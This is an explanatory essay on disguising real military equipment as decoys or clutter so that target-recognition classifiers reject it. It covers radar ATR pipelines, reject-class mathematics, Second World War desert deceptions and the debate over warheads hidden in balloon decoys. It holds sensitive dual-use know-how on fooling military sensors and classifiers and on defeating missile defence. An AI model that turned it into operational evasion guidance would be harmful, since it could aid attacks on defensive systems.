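# Disguising real military equipment as decoys or clutter to exploit the reject classes of target classifiers

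## How a target classifier comes to dismiss an object

Automatic target recognition is software that finds military objects in sensor images and sorts them by type. In the 1990s its main job was to point human analysts to the few spots worth examining in very large radar images. It now also helps steer weapons. Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the average range of recognition software on drones at 1 km in combat, up from 300 metres.

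The target classifier is the part of the software that assigns an object to a category such as tank, truck or decoy. Most of what a sensor records is of no military interest, so the software has to dismiss far more than it accepts. Designers often train it to recognize what to dismiss, such as trees, wrecks, civilian cars and inflatable tanks. An adversary can try to exploit this by leaving a real tank in plain view and making it look like something the software ignores. Whether this training gives an adversary something new to imitate depends first on how the software dismisses objects.

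A target is whatever the user of the system wants to find, and clutter is everything else in the scene, natural or man-made. The survey *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (2018) notes that the distinction depends on the application. A confuser is a real object that is not a target but resembles one, such as a truck with the outline of an armoured carrier. US doctrine, quoted by Robitaille (2025) in a paper for the European land forces' organisation Finabel, defines a decoy as an imitation "intended to deceive enemy surveillance devices or mislead enemy evaluation".

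### From sensor image to decision

Much of the published work uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical three-stage design to MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Prescreening throws out ground that obviously holds no target, discrimination separates real targets from natural clutter among the remaining candidates, and classification assigns a type. Researchers now usually group the first two stages as "detection".

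An early Lincoln system still helps show where objects drop out, because its designers counted what was left after each stage. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes tests of the system on 5 km² of ground and on images of 339 vehicles, 162 of them under radar camouflage.

The prescreener takes the radar brightness x of each point and compares it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the ground around it. It keeps the point if

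(x − μ) / σ > K,

where K is a threshold that the designers choose. A vehicle that does not stand out from its surroundings is lost here. The discriminator then fits a vehicle-sized rectangle over each candidate and measures its texture. A vehicle returns much of its radar power from a few very bright points, while trees and scrub spread the power more evenly, so a vehicle with the texture of vegetation is lost at this stage. Last, the classifier compares each survivor with stored templates of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer, 72 templates per type to cover all headings. If the best match scores under 0.7, the system labels the object clutter.

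| After this stage | False alarms per km² | Camouflaged vehicles still in play |
|---|---|---|
| Prescreening | 30 | 82% |
| Discrimination | 3 | 75% |
| Classification | 0.3 | 70% |

Of every hundred camouflaged vehicles, 18 didn't stand out enough to be detected, 7 were rejected for having the wrong texture, and 5 reached the classifier but were labelled as clutter. Most of the losses came from concealment, but the camouflage was designed to hide the vehicles, and nobody had shaped them to resemble a building or a bridge. The classifier dismissed 16% of the camouflaged howitzers that reached it, 4% of the personnel carriers and none of the tanks. All the uncamouflaged vehicles passed every stage, but this means little because the designers had set the thresholds on those same images.

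Current systems mostly use neural networks instead of templates, but they work in a similar order. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a periscope camera system in which one network detects vessels and another then sorts them into military and civilian classes. In one example, the top class for a whaling ship was "training ship", a fairly civilian class, at 28% confidence, followed by "patrol boat", a military class, at 20%. The ship's harpoon had raised the military score. A display of the image regions that contributed to the score let the operator spot the mistake.

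That operator takes part in the last step, the decision, where an object can also be dismissed. Arrangements for this step vary widely. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes a US system in which analysts reviewed the software's labels along with the image and the best-matching templates. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) cites the defence ministry's account that software on Ukraine's long-range drones puts a tracking marker on an object once it recognises a valid target, then guides the final dive. An object that such software took for a decoy would presumably get no marker.

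Outside the military, a classifier's rejection of an object often leads to more care. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, give the examples of a self-driving car that slows or stops for an object it cannot identify, and a diagnostic program that refers an unfamiliar scan to a doctor. A target classifier that rejects an object may instead move on.

### Three ways to reject

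A "reject class" is any output that means "not a target". Designers can create one with a named category, a threshold on familiarity, or a rule outside the classifier, and a disguise has to work differently against each.

A named category is the most direct. The designers collect examples of what the system should ignore and train the classifier on them under a label of their own, such as "decoy", "confuser" or "background". A neural network ends in one number per class, a logit, which is higher the better the object fits. With K target classes and one reject class there are K + 1 logits, z(1) to z(K+1), and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

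p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K)) + exp(z(K+1))]

Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, call this the "garbage class" approach and note that a high probability for the extra class forces all the others down. Suppose there are two target classes, and an object scores 3 for tank, 1 for truck and 2 for decoy. Softmax gives tank 67%, truck 9% and decoy 24%. Now raise the decoy score to 4 and leave the rest alone. Tank falls to 26% and decoy rises to 71%. The object fits the tank class exactly as well as before; it loses because it fits the decoy class better. (A real change to a vehicle would normally shift all the logits somewhat, as the network computes them from the same features.)

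The weak point of a named category is its coverage. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, observed that an "other" class can always be trained, but never on every possible unknown object. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, divide what a network must reject into known unknowns, which the designers had examples of, and unknown unknowns, which first turn up in use. When Bisgin and colleagues compared rejection methods on large collections of photographs, most did well on the kinds of unwanted object included in training and tended to do poorly on new kinds.

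A familiarity threshold needs no examples of what to ignore. The network has only its K target classes, and the system rejects whatever fits none of them well enough, which is novelty rejection. The simplest version takes the largest logit as the score:

S = max[z(1), …, z(K)], and reject if S < δ

Here δ is the threshold. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) proposed this maximum-logit score because softmax discards much of the information about how strongly the network responds. Logits of 3 and 1 give the first class a probability of 88%, and so do logits of −3 and −5, though the second object fits neither class. A threshold between −3 and 3 on the maximum logit accepts the first object and rejects the second.

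With δ at 2.5, the system accepts the tank that scored 3, however much it is made to resemble a wreck, unless the tank score itself drops. The disguise has to remove the object's likeness to every target type at once. In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) call such a rejection a "false novelty" and expected it to be the harder kind of attack because the attacker may have to lower several logits together.

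An object can also score low because it falls between two known classes, like a vehicle that could be either a tank or a howitzer but is a target in both cases. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) stresses that rejecting an input as ambiguous differs from rejecting it as unknown.

Military designs can combine a category with a threshold. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025), which comes partly from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, divides vehicles into "mission targets", which the system should name, "in-library confusers", which are used in training without their names, and "out-of-library confusers", which appear only in testing. The network describes each object internally as a list of 128 numbers. Training pushes these numbers towards zero for confusers and makes their overall magnitude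 large for mission targets. The system then rejects any object whose magnitude is too small. It has no output called "confuser", but the confusers used in training affect which objects it rejects.

Rules outside the classifier can also dismiss an object. Software may label a tank correctly, and a later rule may still remove it from the list as "already destroyed" or as something another unit has dealt with. Such a rule would remove a working tank that passes for a wreck. Context can also count against an object before it reaches the classifier. The 1997 system scored candidates on the terrain they stood in, on changes at the spot and on how they grouped with other objects, and added those scores to its measure of how target-like each one was.

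### Why designers accept the risk of rejecting real targets

A classifier that has no way to reject an object must assign it to one of the classes it was trained on. For example, a network trained on digits will label a letter of the alphabet as a digit. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022), based on work done partly at the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that existing target recognisers had not handled classes absent from their training well.

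The volume of imagery makes this worse. Novak and colleagues expected the Global Hawk drone to image 140,000 km² in a day, an area roughly the size of North Korea. The 1993 prescreener's rate of 30 false alarms per km² would produce 4.2 million false alarms a day, and the full system's rate of 0.3 would produce 42,000. These are rough estimates because the ground, radar and resolution would differ, but nobody could employ enough analysts to check 4.2 million alarms a day. False alarms can also waste missiles on decoys, such as inflatable launchers, and may kill civilians, such as the crew of a fishing boat.

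A false alarm is a non-target that the system treats as a target, and a miss is a real target that the system dismisses. If a system detects 70% of real targets, its miss rate is 30%. Moving a threshold usually reduces one error and increases the other, so a stricter test accepts fewer confusers but rejects more real vehicles.

In the 1997 tests, one classifier made both errors, rejecting real targets and accepting confusers. Novak and colleagues had built its templates from ten vehicles, among them a T-72 tank, and then tried it on a second T-72 with fuel drums on the back. It called that tank "unknown" in 39 of 255 images, about 15%, although nobody had set out to fool it. It correctly rejected two confusers, a Humvee and an M35 truck, in 438 of 499 images, and most of its mistakes there came from taking the Humvee for an M113 personnel carrier. After the researchers enhanced the resolution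 of the images, the classifier rejected the tank with the drums in only 23 and the confusers in 471. The trade-off between misses and false alarms is therefore not fixed, and better sensing can reduce both.

Somebody still has to choose the threshold. Flynn and colleagues set theirs where the share of confusers correctly rejected exceeds the share of mission targets wrongly rejected by the widest margin. That rule gives the two error rates equal weight, which is reasonable for a laboratory comparison. In a war the right weights depend on what the target can do if it survives and on who is standing near the false alarm. (Readers who go to this literature should know that Flynn and colleagues count rejecting a confuser as the "positive" result, so their "false positive" is a miss.)

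### Four deceptions

Armies have several ways to mislead a system like this, and arguments about reject classes go wrong when they run them together.

Netting, smoke and radar camouflage are meant to hide a vehicle from detection, so that the classifier never receives it. A disguised vehicle is detected but mistaken for something else. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) makes this distinction for explosive drone boats approaching a port monitored by cameras. If a boat is hidden from the camera, radar still tracks it, and a radar track with no matching camera detection can set off an alarm. If the boat passes for a fishing vessel, both radar and camera detect it, so there is no mismatch to trigger that alarm.

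The classic use of decoys is to cause false alarms by making a fake look real, so that the enemy spends ammunition or moves forces for nothing. Robitaille recalls the inflatable Sherman tanks that the Allies used to draw German attention to Calais before D-Day. Such deception is a large part of why designers want software that can recognise a decoy. Ukraine's ministry says its drones recognise decoys by geometry, surface texture and heat.

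A disguise can also make one real target look like another, for example by making a valuable missile launcher look like an ordinary supply truck. If supply trucks are on the target list, the enemy may still attack, though perhaps later or with a smaller weapon.

The remaining deception makes a real target look like something to be ignored. The sensor records the vehicle and the detection stage finds it, but the system then classifies it as a decoy, wreck, civilian vehicle or unknown. This differs from passing as another target only in whether the software lists the imitated object as a target. In the 1997 tests, the M548 carrier was a target and the M35 truck was a confuser. A tank disguised as an M548 would have stayed in the analysts' target count under the wrong name, while one disguised as an M35 should have been labelled "unknown".

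One view is that reject classes make this deception worse, because a class for decoys or wrecks gives the adversary a definite appearance to copy, and a good copy makes the classifier miss a real target. Another is that they add little, because armies could always hide equipment or pass it off as harmless, and the adversary must still find out what the software ignores and build a disguise that works on it. A third is that the risk depends on what happens after a rejection, since a tank labelled "decoy" is safe if the system drops it but much less safe if a second sensor or a person then checks it.

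## The case that a reject class gives the adversary something to imitate

The argument that reject classes invite disguise starts from the fact that a classifier learns to dismiss decoys from examples, which in a war are made by the adversary. A spammer usually has to guess what a filter was trained on, but an army that builds inflatable tanks knows what they look like, where it tends to put them and what is wrong with them. It doesn't know which images the other side collected or which features the network learned from them, but it can make a fair guess and improve it by watching which decoys the other side attacks and which it has stopped attacking. Reuss (1993), in *Surprise and Deception in the Early War Years, 1940-1942*, lists intelligence among the elements of a successful deception, partly because the deceiver needs to know how well the enemy is receiving the false story. Untouched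 decoys give some of that information, although the enemy may have left them alone because it is short of missiles.

Normally, a decoy that the enemy recognises has failed, and the money spent on it is lost. But if the enemy's software has a class for such decoys, the owner can recover some value by making a real launcher look like one of them. Missile-defence engineers call the equivalent trick with warheads anti-simulation. The old decoys also help hide the disguised launcher, since one more apparent dummy among twenty known dummies does not look out of place.

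Disguising real equipment as a decoy may also be easier than making a good decoy. A fake tank has to match a real one in everything the enemy's sensors check, from shape to heat, and one flaw may give it away. A real tank disguised as a fake has to fail only some of those checks, which is generally easier than passing them all. But a tank with its engine running is hot whatever it looks like, and a classifier that relies on several cues may not reject a target because of one flaw. The argument is strongest for equipment that stands still, such as a gun or a parked launcher.

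A decoy works by drawing attention, so the enemy looks at it more closely and often discovers the mistake afterwards. Geoffrey Barkas, the film director who ran British camouflage in the Middle East during the Second World War, joked that camouflage men must be among the few sane people who long to be bombed. His unit had built a dummy railhead in the desert, and more than 100 bombs fell on it. When a real tank is successfully disguised as a decoy, the system classifies it as one, no missile arrives, and nobody inspects a wreck. The designers therefore don't get the corrected example they would need to retrain the classifier, at least until the tank does something that reveals it.

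Deception planners have long preferred to work with an enemy's existing beliefs, because it is easier to maintain a belief than to create a new one. *Weaving the Tangled Web* (Rein, 2018), a US Army collection of case studies, calls this the "Magruder Principle". Planners usually have to work out what an enemy commander believes, but a reject class builds part of that belief into the software, where it stays until someone retrains it. Rein also quotes a soldiers' joke, "The enemy diversion you are ignoring is his main attack", which applies to real equipment that a classifier rejects as a decoy.

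### A worked example

A classifier with classes for tank, truck and decoy might give a real tank scores of 4, 2 and 3, which softmax converts to 67% for tank and 24% for decoy. If a disguise raises the decoy score to 4.5 and leaves the other two unchanged, decoy becomes the top class at 59% and tank falls to 36%.

The ratio between two softmax probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores:

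p(decoy) / p(tank) = exp(z(decoy) − z(tank))

The label changes to decoy once the decoy score passes the tank score, so this disguise had to gain just over one point. Without the decoy class, the classifier would still label the same disguised vehicle a tank, with 88% probability. This assumes that the tank and truck scores stay the same, though in practice a network trained without decoys would learn somewhat different features. To change the tank label, the disguise would have to lower the tank score by more than two points, below the truck score. Even then the vehicle would only pass as a truck, which the enemy may also want to hit.

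The obvious reply is that a model without a decoy class calls decoys tanks as well. An inflatable tank with a decoy score of 5 shows the problem:

| Object | Scores (tank, truck, decoy) | Model with a decoy class | Model without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tank | 4, 2, 3 | Tank, 67% | Tank, 88% |
| Disguised tank | 4, 2, 4.5 | Decoy, 59% | Tank, 88% |
| Inflatable tank | 4, 2, 5 | Decoy, 71% | Tank, 88% |

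The model without the decoy class gives all three objects the same answer. It resists the disguise only because it cannot tell a tank from a balloon, and an enemy who knew this would deploy more balloons instead of disguising tanks. So the example shows only that adding the decoy class reduces false alarms but causes some misses, and that the adversary can choose some of those misses. Whether the class is worth adding depends on how many decoys and how many disguised tanks are in the field.

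The model still assigns the disguised tank a 36% chance of being a tank, compared with 26% for the inflatable. The disguise works only if the system acts on the top label and discards the other probabilities.

### El Alamein

The British army used its own exposed dummies against an enemy in Egypt in October 1942. The Eighth Army under Bernard Montgomery faced the German and Italian Panzer Army Africa on a 30-mile front between the Mediterranean and the Qattara Depression, a basin of salt marsh and soft sand that tanks could hardly cross. Montgomery meant to attack in the north on 23 October, and Operation Bertram was the plan to make the enemy expect the attack in the south about two weeks later. His chief of staff compared the ground to a billiard table and told the planners that they had to hide a thousand tanks and a thousand guns on it, though he said this was impossible.

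In his account of Bertram in Rein's collection, Gary Linhart explains that the camouflage coverings used in Europe made vehicles stand out more in the desert, where there was no foliage to blend into. So Barkas's men made things look like other things. They lined the walls of about a hundred old trenches with petrol cans, and British airmen sent to find the 2,000 tons of fuel could not see it. They stacked boxes of food in the shape of lorries.

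The army disguised its tanks with the "Sunshield", a canvas canopy on a light frame that made a tank look like a lorry from the air. British pilots found it convincing from as low as 500 feet. The army put out 722 of them. (Linhart gives 700, and the military-history website Weapons and Warfare gives 772, perhaps a slip.) From early October the Sunshields stood empty among real lorries in an assembly area called Martello, so that the Germans would get used to seeing an inactive lorry park. On the nights of 20 to 22 October the tanks drove up from the rear and moved under the canopies, while the army put dummy tanks where they had been.

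The field guns had a similar cover, the "Cannibal", which hid a gun together with its limber, a small ammunition cart. According to Linhart, 360 guns stood behind the northern front for a month disguised as supply lorries. They then moved to their firing positions at night, still covered.

Sunshields and Cannibals don't quite match a reject class, because lorries were legitimate targets and a German pilot might well have bombed one. But an intelligence officer looking for signs of an offensive would have been counting tanks and guns, and for that purpose a lorry park was background.

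A closer example comes from the south, where the British set up dummy artillery at the edge of the Munassib Depression from 15 October. Linhart counts three regiments, which at full strength would have had 72 guns. The troops first camouflaged the dummies as carefully as real batteries, then let the camouflage lapse so that the enemy would recognise them as dummies. After the battle had begun in the north, the British replaced them with real guns at night and kept these completely still for a day. History of War's *Operation Bertram* (2017) reports that the trap then caught a column of German armour. In the version told by Weapons and Warfare, the column was probing what it took for a "harmless decoy position" when the supposed dummies opened fire.

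According to Linhart, the swap had a larger purpose. Obvious dummies in the south suggested that the real attack would come in the north. This was true, and the rest of Bertram was trying to conceal it. Once real guns replaced the dummies, the Germans were supposed to conclude that the dummies had been covering for a main attack in the south. The double bluff therefore required the British to give the Germans an accurate hint for several days.

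The real guns at Munassib also did not need to look like dummies, because the trick relied on the enemy remembering that dummies had stood there. A classifier that judges each image separately might have recognised the guns at once, while a system that keeps a list of known decoy positions and skips them would have been much easier to fool. To exploit a reject class in the strict sense, the British would have had to make the real guns look like the dummies as well.

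### How good the evidence is

Most of the story comes from the people who carried out the deception. Barkas told it in a memoir, *The camouflage story* (Barkas and Barkas, 1952). Linhart relies on that book and on the memoir of Charles Richardson, the staff officer who planned Bertram. A wartime army file, catalogued with the War Office's *Western Desert deception, dummy Tomahawk aircraft* (1942), holds notes on the plan and 51 photographs of dummies, dumps and other devices. These sources are good evidence of what the British built, but much weaker evidence of what the Germans believed.

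According to *Alam Halfa and Alamein* (1967), New Zealand's official history of the battle, the Panzer Army knew that there were dummy vehicles behind the British lines. Its intelligence staff thought the British were using them only to misdirect air attacks, as both sides had for some time been doing with dummy aircraft around little-used landing grounds. The official history puts the number of dummy vehicles at about 4,000 or even more. As real vehicles replaced them, German air reconnaissance kept reporting no important changes. This is the best support from Axis records for the idea that knowing about fakes can mislead. The Germans had a sensible explanation for the dummies and apparently never considered that real vehicles might replace them.

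Linhart writes that British fighters let no reconnaissance flight through after 18 October. The tanks moved under their Sunshields two to four days later, so no German reconnaissance pilot can have seen an occupied Sunshield before the battle. Richardson was pleased when intercepted Luftwaffe messages from the last week read "Nothing to Report", but the Luftwaffe had no view of the area for most of that week.

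The Cannibals had a harder test, since real guns stood under them for weeks while some flights still got through. But the Germans may already have been seeing very little, because the Axis command also failed to notice when gales on 16 and 17 October tore many of the timber and canvas vehicles apart.

The gap is more serious for Munassib. The dummies went up on 15 October, and the British let the camouflage deteriorate a few days later. That left German aircrews at most three days to notice, and possibly none. Troops on the ground may have seen it. History of War states that the Germans did notice, but cites no German document.

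The ambush is also less certain than the swap. Linhart describes the swap but mentions no tank attack. If the tanks belonged to the 21st Panzer Division, the main German armoured force in the south, they must have attacked before the division left for the north on 26 October. That is possible, but it leaves only two or three days for the swap, the day of stillness and the attack. *Alam Halfa and Alamein* warns that later writers on this part of the front stressed that the British corps only had to hold the division in place, although the corps had orders to destroy the enemy forces in front of it. The swap at Munassib probably happened much as described, and the ambush may have. But the claim that German tanks drove at the guns because their crews took them for dummies rests on British accounts.

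Bertram's effect on the battle as a whole is also debatable. Winston Churchill told Parliament that the camouflage had achieved "complete tactical surprise", which Linhart thinks is a bit exaggerated. On 16 October the Panzer Army expected an attack between 20 and 25 October, so the attempt to mislead it about the date had failed. It was less accurate about the place, as a report of 10 October put the main weight of the attack towards the south, with "perhaps" another thrust along the coast road. General von Thoma, who commanded the German armour, said after his capture that he still expected the main effort in the south after the fighting had begun.

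Linhart takes the 21st Panzer Division's late move as a sign that the deception worked. But he also reports that the Panzer Army had only enough fuel to move its armoured reserve once, and a commander in that position has good reason to wait even if nobody is deceiving him. According to Weapons and Warfare, Barkas himself said that none of his colleagues was foolish enough to think that stick, string and canvas had won the battle.

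### Guns among wrecks and a ruined waterworks

The Germans had done something similar the year before. The US Military Intelligence Service's *German Antiaircraft Artillery* (1943) describes how, in July 1941, they placed guns among Italian artillery abandoned after earlier battles. Nobody noticed the guns until they opened fire. An Allied intelligence service had no reason to invent a German success, so this is in one respect better evidence than anything from Munassib. The guns passed as battlefield debris, and the report mentions no dummies or alterations. However, the account is only two sentences long and names no place or unit, and the Germans may have picked the spot for convenience rather than concealment.

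During the siege of Tobruk in Libya, also in 1941, British camouflage troops hid gunboats under dummy wrecked barges in a harbour that already contained several real wrecks. They could not hide the plant that supplied most of the town's drinking water, because the Italians had built it and the enemy knew exactly where it was. After an air raid missed the plant, a camouflage officer, Peter Proud, made it look as if it had been hit. His men painted a black hole on the roof and one side, knocked down a disused chimney, and brought in rubble and wrecked vehicles. The bombers did not attack the plant again.

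The enemy had already identified the water plant correctly. If the disguise worked, it did so by persuading them that they had destroyed the plant. Software that drops targets from its list as "already destroyed" could make the same mistake, however well it recognises buildings.

This account is also British, and the bombers may have left the water plant alone for other reasons. Proud had better evidence that some of his ordinary decoys had worked. A captured German airman was carrying reconnaissance photographs on which someone had marked Proud's dummy aircraft as real. The water plant story comes with no similar evidence, such as a German photograph with the plant marked "destroyed".

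## Missile warheads disguised as balloon decoys

The desert stories lack good evidence of what the deceived side believed, whereas no country has tried disguising a nuclear warhead as a decoy in a war. Physicists and officials have still argued for decades over whether a warhead could pass for one, in far more technical detail than anyone has published on disguised tanks.

Anti-simulation means disguising a warhead as a decoy. In the best-known proposal, an attacker puts the warhead inside a balloon and releases it among dozens of empty ones. Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues (2000) concluded in *Countermeasures* that this would defeat the missile defence the United States was then planning, and people who work on missile defence still argue about that conclusion.

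### Why the disguise suits space

The engines of an intercontinental missile burn for three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space, which takes 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the US mainland, before falling through the atmosphere in less than a minute. These figures come from the American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). The main US defence against such missiles, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, attacks warheads while they are coasting. Its rockets in Alaska and California each carry a "kill vehicle", a small craft that uses infrared sensors to steer into the warhead and destroy it by collision.

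During that stretch gravity is practically the only force on the warhead, and it accelerates every object at the same rate:

a = GM / r²

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Earth and r is the distance from its centre. The mass of the object itself does not appear, so a balloon and a warhead that leave the missile at the same speed and in the same direction follow the same path. In air they would soon separate, because drag slows an object at the rate

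a = ρv²CA / 2m

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, C a number that depends on shape, A the frontal area and m the mass. A balloon has a lot of area and very little mass, so air slows it far more than a warhead. In space ρ is close to zero and this difference disappears. On the way down it returns: the National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), a study that Congress requested, puts the height at which light decoys start to lag noticeably at between 70 and 100 km.

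Spent rocket stages, insulation and other debris also coast with the warhead, so the defence has to pick the warhead out of a cloud of objects even if the attacker releases no decoys. Missile-defence engineers call this task discrimination.

As with tanks, disguising a real warhead may be easier than building convincing copies of it, because the attacker only has to make sure that nothing distinguishes the loaded balloon from the empty ones. Gronlund (2000), in *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*, adds that the balloons could all differ slightly in shape. If they were identical, the defence could look for the odd one out. Varying them leaves the defence with no warhead signature to search for and no standard empty balloon to compare the others with.

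The defence can ignore anything that looks like a balloon, which lets a disguised warhead through, or shoot at every balloon, which may use up its interceptors. The American Physical Society counts 44 interceptors and says the defence would fire four or five at each object it could not identify, so it has enough for about ten objects.

Disguising a warhead as a balloon decoy can work even against a classifier with no reject class. A defence that dismisses everything it takes for a balloon will miss the warhead, and one that dismisses none of the balloons will have so many false alarms that it may miss the warhead anyway.

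### The 2000 study

President Bill Clinton was due to decide in autumn 2000 whether to start building a national missile defence. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and the Security Studies Program at MIT organised a panel of eleven physicists and engineers to assess the proposed system. The panel was able to use only published information because the Pentagon had by then chosen the types of interceptor and sensor.

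The panel made assumptions that favoured the defence. It assessed the full system planned for 2010 or later, with every radar, satellite and interceptor in place and working as well as physics allows. It also assumed that the attacker could build a long-range missile and a nuclear warhead small enough to fit on it, since the system was meant to stop such a country. The panel then examined what else that country could do.

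Sessler and colleagues examined three countermeasures in detail, one of them the balloons. They went through the ways in which the planned sensors might find the loaded one:

- Ground-based radars could compare the reflections from the balloons.
- The sensors could look for differences in motion or shape, since a heavy object inside might affect how a balloon moves.
- Infrared sensors on satellites and on the kill vehicle could compare temperatures and how they changed, since a warhead stores heat.

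According to Gronlund, a member of the panel, the panel found that an attacker could readily make balloons with no distinguishing feature that the planned sensors could observe. More accurate sensors of the same kinds would not help, because there would be no difference to measure. The defence would have to shoot at all the balloons, and the attacker could release more balloons than the defence had interceptors.

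The panel also argued that the attacker has the advantage of moving second. The defence must settle on its hardware years ahead and test it in a fairly open society, while the attacker can study the published design and prepare in secret. The attacker would therefore know roughly which sensors a classifier uses before choosing a disguise.

Sessler and colleagues neither built nor flew the balloons, and wrote that their analysis was "based on thinking, because observing is not possible". They also opposed deployment because they expected Russia and China to react badly, so a reader may fairly treat the report as the case for one side. But the technical argument can be judged separately from the politics, and Gronlund wrote six months later that nobody had publicly disputed it.

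Critics had instead raised two practical objections. One was that a new missile power would struggle to build such countermeasures and could not test them enough to trust them. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the Pentagon's missile-defence organisation, made this argument and thought the uncertainty might deter an attack. Gronlund replied that the attacker could do the necessary tests on the ground or from aircraft, and that countries such as North Korea did not demand high reliability. The United States had declared one North Korean missile operational after a single test flight.

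The other objection was that the defence could adapt. Gronlund agreed that it might, but expected new hardware to take years, during which the attacker could adapt too. She and her colleagues wanted an independent "red team" to build countermeasures with the technology available to such a state. They wanted the Pentagon to test the system against those countermeasures before deploying it.

Clinton decided in September 2000 not to authorise deployment and mentioned open questions about countermeasures. His successor, George W. Bush, ordered that a system be in service by 2004.

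### What the interceptors had to tell apart

In 1997 and 1998, the Pentagon sent kill vehicles past a mock warhead and a group of other objects to record how the objects appeared, without trying to hit anything. Wright (2019) reports in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* that the kill vehicle could not distinguish some of the objects from the warhead. Later tests left those objects out.

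The number of decoys also fell. Under plans from 1997, nine or ten objects would have accompanied the warhead in early intercept tests. Boese's *Next U.S. Missile Defense Test To Have Three Decoys* reports that the Pentagon cut this to three balloons in 1998 and to one in July 1999. Critics said the Pentagon was avoiding failure. Officials answered that early tests should have few variables, so that engineers could find the cause of any failure, and that harder tests would follow. Limiting variables in early tests is normal engineering practice, and the main aim at that stage was to find out whether one object could hit another in space at all.

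The table gives Wright's account of the decoys and omits tests in which the balloons did not deploy properly or the interceptor failed early.

| Test | Decoys | Appearance to the kill vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999, January 2000 | One large balloon | About six times as bright as the warhead |
| July and December 2001 | One somewhat smaller balloon | Probably more than three times as bright |
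| March and October 2002 | The same balloon and two small ones | Large one about three times as bright, small ones clearly dimmer than the warhead |
| September 2006, September 2007 | None | |
| June 2014 | Apparently two | The Missile Defense Agency rated the task near its minimum level of difficulty |
| May 2017 | Apparently one | Much dimmer than the warhead |

Brightness matters because the kill vehicle's sensor records each object as a point of light until a second or two before impact, when it is too late to change course by much. Until then, the vehicle's computer can distinguish objects only by their brightness in a few infrared bands and how that brightness fluctuates. Before each test, engineers loaded the computer with the expected values for the warhead and the other objects, and it searched for the best match. The early radar classifiers also matched templates, but in these tests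 the people who wrote the templates knew which decoys would be there.

A failed test in July 2000 suggested how much the system relied on this. A television crew was filming Kadish when he learned that the decoy balloon had not deployed properly. "The decoy is not going to look exactly like what we expected," he said, adding that this gave the system a problem he and his colleagues had not expected. The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its rocket, so nobody found out whether the misshapen balloon would have confused it.

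The successful tests show that a kill vehicle can hit a warhead in space, and that it can choose the right object when it has data on what each one looks like and they look different. They provide very little evidence about anti-simulation, and do not show that a disguised warhead would get through, because Wright describes no test in which the warhead itself was disguised. The closest evidence comes from the fly-bys, which showed that some objects looked like the warhead, but those objects were decoys rather than warheads in balloons.

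Official advisers shared part of this criticism. In 2010 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, told the Missile Defense Agency that its record of interceptions was good, but that the conditions often did not make discrimination difficult. In a summary quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, JASON also wrote that "much remains to be learned" about whether countermeasures are feasible and effective in practice, which is a reason for caution about the critics' claims too.

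According to the American Physical Society, no flight test of the system had included what the Pentagon's testing office calls complex countermeasures by 2021. The agency says testing also sends "a credible message" to the international community about US ability to defeat missiles, which makes missiles less valuable to potential adversaries. The physicists think this purpose discourages harder tests, because they are more likely to fail in public. Each test also costs $200 million to $300 million.

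### The case for the defenders

*No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (Breaking Defense, 2022) reports that the Missile Defense Agency disagreed with the first edition of the physicists' study. The system's defenders also have some support from the Pentagon's testing office, which is separate from the agency. In 2024 the office concluded that the system had demonstrated it could defend the United States against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures". The dispute is largely about whether a warhead in a balloon would count as simple. Sessler and colleagues thought that any country able to build the missile could also hide its warhead in a balloon.

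The history of real decoy programmes gives some reason to doubt this. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* reports that the United States had spent $1.9 billion (about $9.4 billion in 2024 money) on its main programme by 1978, with mixed results. An early package for the navy's Polaris missile took nearly three years to deliver and was badly matched to the Soviet defence, partly because its decoys were too small for Soviet radars to see. In 1969, air force planners concluded that the least risky attack against a sophisticated defence used only real warheads. In a Soviet trial in 1961, radar operators reportedly distinguished the missile from inflatable decoys and intercepted it. That account comes from Grigory Kisunko, who designed the defence and had reason to remember it as a success, but the institute that developed the decoys wrote that a state commission thought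 highly of its work.

Most of these failures involved chaff, jammers or decoys that imitated a warhead. Anti-simulation is supposed to avoid the difficulty of imitation, so these failures are weaker evidence against it. CSIS notes that the United States also tested balloons that enclose a warhead, but does not give the results. Its stronger argument is that an attacker without a copy of the American sensors cannot be sure that a disguise works on them, and that a software update may defeat the disguise without the attacker knowing. How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the attacker wants. Superpower planners needed to be nearly certain that their warheads would arrive, while a small state that wants to deter an invasion may accept a fair chance.

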